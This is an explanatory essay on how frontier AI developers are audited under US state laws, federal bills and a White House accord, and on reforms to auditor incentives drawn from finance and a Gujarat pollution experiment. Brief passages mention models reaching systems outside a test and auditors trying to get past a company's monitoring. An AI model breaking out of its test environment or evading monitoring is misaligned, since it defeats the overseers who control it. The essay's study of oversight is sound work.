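The main American laws on frontier AI start from the company's own policy. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they have most of the technical knowledge, and gives public bodies the power to verify their claims. They say this approach also produces evidence for later laws while nobody knows which rules would work.

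SB 53 does not require an audit. A developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and, when it releases a new frontier model, report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that. The state learns about problems mainly through incident reports and whistleblowers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework.

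New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). It doesn't require audits either.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose experts contributed to the bill, adds that the act contains rules on the auditor's access and on keeping and publishing the results. The developer's framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance, and the assessment and reduction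 of catastrophic risks, and the developer must update it every year.

The Coalition describes the auditor's task as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and the law. An auditor can correctly find that a company does both even if its models are dangerous. If the framework in the hospital example promised only a one-day hacking test, the auditor could find that the developer kept its promise even if she thought one day was far too short.

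A compulsory audit may also lead companies to make their frameworks vaguer. An auditor can test a promise to stop nine out of ten criminal groups, but a developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" can hardly fail. The act limits this by listing subjects that the framework must cover, so a developer can't drop cybersecurity. The framework is also public, so customers, researchers and legislators can see when a precise promise disappears from the next version.

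The law could reduce the problem further by requiring auditors to report whether the framework is specific enough to audit. Readers would learn more from an opinion that the auditor "could not test four of the twelve commitments" than from a general statement of compliance. The DSA audits suggest that auditors won't volunteer this kind of criticism.

California may eventually produce more detailed standards. The Transparency Coalition reports that SB 813, enacted in 2026, asks a state agency to set up working groups on standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI companies' claims. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, and Virginia is studying whether to license them. None of these measures requires a developer to have an audit. But if California's standards specify what an auditor should test, auditors in Illinois could use them too.

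### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, supported parts of the bill, including the audits. OpenAI had backed state laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

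The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme for the most advanced AI systems. Developers could not release such a system without taking part. Government testers don't depend on the developer for fees and can use classified information about threats. But the department would have to compete with AI companies for staff, and a future administration could cut its budget.

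Neither bill has become law. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

### The White House accord

While the bills wait, the most immediate American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that the two-page document calls for:

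1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
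4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

This arrangement closely resembles the three lines model from finance, with an external auditor added. It also responds to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of cases in which their models reached systems outside a test.

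The third layer requires auditors to assess whether a control works, which takes more than checking paperwork or confirming that the control exists. An auditor would have to try to get past it, as METR did with Anthropic's monitoring. If the companies take the wording seriously, the accord could produce stronger evidence than the first DSA audits did.

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

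- By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to adopt minimum internal standards for the controls. It will also try to convene an independent committee of its board to check whether it is keeping to the accord.

The timing is awkward for the auditors because a company has to hire one a month before it needs to have the minimum standards she would use as criteria. The early start could help if she comments on drafts of the standards, but she would then be assessing controls she had helped to shape. Because the standards are described as "internal", each company will probably have its own. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards and best practices, but with no deadline. Until common standards exist, a finding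 that the controls work at Google won't be comparable with the same finding at Meta.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The parts of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* are also less precise than the accord. They describe an auditor who will "monitor model safety", which could mean a full assessment of the controls or an occasional look at test results. Because the auditor reports to a committee of the board, the public may learn only that an audit took place.

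The accord creates no new legal requirements and states no penalty for a company that misses the deadlines. Trump called it morally binding. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also describes it as non-binding and unclear about the consequences of not complying. In New York, even a legal duty with daily fines produced few published audits while nobody enforced it. But the accord has only six signatories, all of them famous, so journalists can easily check whether each one has hired an auditor.

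None of the three news reports on the December deadlines names an auditor chosen by any of the companies. Anthropic may be closest to having one, since it already works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture, and the accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor. But METR's assessment of research acceleration would not satisfy the third layer, for which someone would need to test whether Anthropic's internal controls are working, including those meant to stop its models from breaking into other people's systems.

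## Who pays and checks the auditors?

The White House accord commits six AI companies to outside checks of their safety controls, but it doesn't define what makes an auditor qualified or independent. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece in *Fortune*, warns that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may do audits could bring her firm more customers. Other industries have had the same problem, though, and some have tested fixes.

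### How a client can shape its own audit

A company can influence the result of its audit by choosing an auditor known to be lenient, or by buying so many other services from her that she fears losing the account. It can also limit what she examines and control who reads the report. HireVue, which makes software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. Raji and colleagues report in *Outsider Oversight* that the audit covered the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and included no independent test of its data or models. HireVue handled all public communication about the results, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a confidentiality agreement.

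The best-known audit failures come from finance. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also sold it consulting, and many people think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in Asian bank accounts probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for years, partly by relying on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank. An auditor of AI systems makes a similar mistake if she takes the company's word for which model its customers use.

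Research on more ordinary audits has found similar problems. According to Raji and colleagues, drivers are less likely to return to a testing station that has failed their car, and stations with more opportunities to sell other services are more likely to pass cars that break the emissions limits. Financial auditors do worse work for clients who seem willing to buy other services later. But one study found no such effect on the quality of expert reports for takeover targets.

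AI companies can also withhold access. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic's research, but it will also want access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators in this position may feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have needed a yearly environmental audit, and they used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also decertify auditors who filed false reports.

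These safeguards didn't work. Plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost to take, so some auditors probably didn't take all of them. *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013) reports that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit on particulate emissions, but the standard audits identified only 7% as over the limit.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

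- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
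- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit, often by a small margin. The new system reduced these false readings by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from the selection of more honest firms.

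About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the four economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

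The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, which fits how the regulator punished violations. The plants that reduced their pollution were those that risked a serious penalty. The regulator warned of closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was just over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each of the four changes contributed, because they introduced them as a package. They also followed the plants for only two years, and acknowledge that backcheckers and auditors might learn to collude. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state, using software that prevents both the auditors and the regulator from influencing who audits whom.

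### Would the same reforms work for AI?

A second engineer can check a pollution reading a week or two later. Some AI audit findings can be checked in a similar way, by recalculating an impact ratio or retesting whether a filter catches hidden text. But two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, because there is no agreed criterion. In such cases, a bonus for matching the second opinion would reward an auditor for guessing what her colleagues will conclude, and penalise one who correctly spots a danger that everyone else missed. It would be safer to pay for accuracy only where the method is fixed. For other judgments, a reviewer could check whether the auditor's evidence supports her conclusion.

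The shortage of auditors is another obstacle. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on evaluations of frontier AI safety. If only three teams are qualified for an audit, choosing among them at random changes little, especially if one has just worked for a competitor. Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AI companies often hire away people with the right mix of skills. New auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex fields, which would make sense for AI.

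Backchecks could be easier. If a supervisor rechecks one audit in five, an auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89% chance of at least one being rechecked, but an auditor with a single client has only a 20% chance. There are so few frontier developers, though, that a supervisor could recheck every audit. Repeating one audit at each of the six companies in the accord would cost $1.8 million to $3.6 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' estimated price for an audit at their lowest assurance level.

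Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Few AI audits go to anyone with similar power, so honest reports might have less effect on AI companies' conduct than they had on the factories.

### Who could pay instead?

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the audited company. The last two columns weigh up each one.

| Who pays | Why it could help | What could still go wrong |
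|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if the auditor underestimates a risk | They have no reason to look beyond the losses they cover |
| A fund run by a regulator | The company can't reward a lenient auditor | A government can cut the fund |
| Businesses that use AI in sensitive or regulated work | They need to know whether the product is reliable | They may not pay to protect anyone else |
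| A levy on the whole industry | No single company controls the money | The industry may control the body that spends it |

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence beyond studies like the one in Gujarat. They wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, since insurers make money by judging risks accurately. Two of Brundage's co-authors work for the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures against AI risks. AIUC also helps fund AVERI, the non-profit Brundage founded to promote frontier AI auditing. AVERI doesn't carry out audits itself.

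The argument for insurers is reasonable for everyday losses, such as when a faulty AI agent deletes a customer's files, but weaker for disasters. An insurer whose policy pays at most $50 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 million or $5 billion, so it has little reason to pay to investigate the larger risk. Brundage and colleagues also think insurance suits the risks of using AI better than the very uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

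Changing who pays won't help much if the company still chooses the auditor, because lenient auditors would still get more work. Raji and colleagues therefore see benefits in having a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor.

### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods

Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. An AI auditor would struggle to stay within these limits. A firm that worked only for the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get nearly 17% of its income from each. It could find clients outside frontier AI, or the limit for AI auditors could be higher. Brundage and colleagues think a higher limit may be necessary.

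Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and still own shares in those companies. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to have no direct financial stake in the company they audit. They also want cooling-off periods, or waiting times, for people who move from a developer to an auditing organisation or the reverse. If a long wait would exclude too many experts, a recent employee could do a narrow technical task under someone else's direction.

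The lead auditor might then put her name to the former employee's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest making lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. They also want audit firms to keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, a rule that would have applied to Arthur Andersen, which did both for Enron.

### Accreditation and a supervisor

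*Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends a formal system for evaluating and potentially accrediting AI auditors. The recommendation draws on ten interviews and a survey of people at 189 organisations connected with AI auditing. Of the 152 respondents, 56 had taken part in an audit and only three were regulators, so the survey reflects the wider field's views more than those of working auditors. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose the key parts of their findings for peer review, which would let outsiders judge the work as well as the auditor's qualifications.

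Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation by a professional organisation to a government licence. Licensing tends to reduce the number of people who can do the work, and research on whether it improves quality is mixed. The evidence for training is better. In one study, food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent.

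Accreditation isn't enough, because Gujarat's auditors were certified and still filed the false reports. Somebody also has to inspect the auditors' work. After Enron, the US Congress created the PCAOB, the accounting oversight board whose audit risk model appeared earlier. It inspects the audits of listed companies and can punish the firms that conduct them. Raji and colleagues cite research finding that its inspections improved audit quality by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Another study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those, mostly foreign, that it was not allowed to inspect.

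Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI, as do Brundage and colleagues. It would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw credentials. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. To stop the industry or one government from controlling the board, they want many of its members to come from outside both AI and auditing, and several governments to share the power to appoint them.

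The PCAOB's model has a gap because listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Similar rules could also lead AI auditors to just follow a checklist. Raji and colleagues note that accounting standards that are too detailed can make auditors complacent and less able to handle unusual cases, which are common in AI, a field that changes every few months.

### Legal protection

An auditor may also soften a report for fear of a lawsuit. Instagram threatened legal action against researchers from the German group AlgorithmWatch, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. A company might sue an auditor whose honest report lowered its share price. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where their work matters most.

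Proposed safe harbours would protect people who test systems in good faith from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. The protection would apply only to those who follow agreed practices, disclose flaws responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers can offer much of this by contract without waiting for a law. Deciding how much protection to give is difficult. If the law also excuses careless auditors, and the developer can use a clean audit as a defence, the victims of a faulty system may have nobody to sue.

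### What exists now

ISO and its partner body, the International Electrotechnical Commission, published ISO/IEC 42006 in 2025. It sets requirements for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including the skills their auditors need. It builds on a general standard for certifiers, which forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems. But the company seeking a certificate chooses and pays the certifier. An auditor qualified to examine a company's risk procedures also may not be able to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon.

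Evaluators of frontier models have written a standard of their own. METR, Transluce, RAND and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, its standard, AEF-1, rules out payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators must also be free to choose their methods. This description comes from people with a stake in the standard, since AVERI is one of the Forum's founders and several of Brundage's co-authors work for other founders. No supervisory board yet exists to punish evaluators who ignore the standard.

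The American accountants' institute (AICPA) and AIUC have announced a joint offering for businesses that buy or sell AI agents. Desai describes it as combining a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants assess a company's controls over matters such as data security, with certification against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Testers examine the agents every quarter. The AICPA's members can sell more examinations, AIUC can sell more certificates and insurance, and Schellman competes for this kind of work. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) predicted a field driven largely by traditional auditors, standards, share prices and venture capital. Quarterly tests are still better than a yearly review of documents, provided the testers are free to report a failure.

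### Private or government auditors?

Government auditors do not depend on a developer's fees and, if the law allows, can demand evidence that a private firm would have to request. Private organisations can pay more and hire faster. Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors with a public supervisor, partly because they doubt that governments will have enough expertise.

Recent events in Washington support some of these doubts. The US government's AI testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), belongs to the Commerce Department. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials, who would report to the White House science adviser and the national cyber director. In November, two former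 officials said that CAISSI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both would help, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. Neither article reports that anyone has changed a finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, so outsiders would find it hard to tell if someone did.

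A government auditor can be better protected than this. The Netherlands Court of Audit is part of the state, but it doesn't answer to the ministers whose algorithms it examines, and it published its findings that six of them failed. But independence doesn't guarantee a good test. Raji and colleagues point out that for years NIST's regular tests of facial recognition didn't measure differences between demographic groups, so they didn't reveal that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Academics and activists drew attention to such gaps first, which is a good reason to keep some auditors outside both government and industry.

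### Do evaluators inside a company lose their distance?

Personal ties could also weaken the independence of Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors with a badge and a desk will join the staff for drinks on Fridays and come to see them almost as friends. Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning the evaluators would gradually adopt the company's view of itself.

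Studies of other kinds of audits give them some support. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient at places they had inspected before. Credit rating teams were less accurate when they dealt directly with clients. But Raji and colleagues also cite evidence that auditors do better work when they know a client well. An outsider can miss a lot if she depends on managers to choose which documents she reads and whom she interviews. One researcher who studied the accounting firm PwC's factory audits blamed this kind of selection for some of the auditors' failures to catch serious violations.

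METR's published disagreement with Anthropic over research acceleration suggests that its team has stayed independent so far, although eleven weeks is a short time for friendships and shared assumptions to form.

The usual remedy is to rotate auditors. American law requires the lead partner on a financial audit to change regularly, and nuclear regulators have long moved their resident inspectors between plants. The evidence on rotating audit partners is mixed. One study found few benefits overall, but it also found that companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, perhaps because the new partner noticed old mistakes.

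An AI evaluator could replace half of its embedded team each year, so the remaining half can teach the newcomers how the company works. It could also have a colleague who has never worked at the company review the full evidence before the team publishes. For this, Anthropic would have to agree in advance to give that colleague access to the redacted material.
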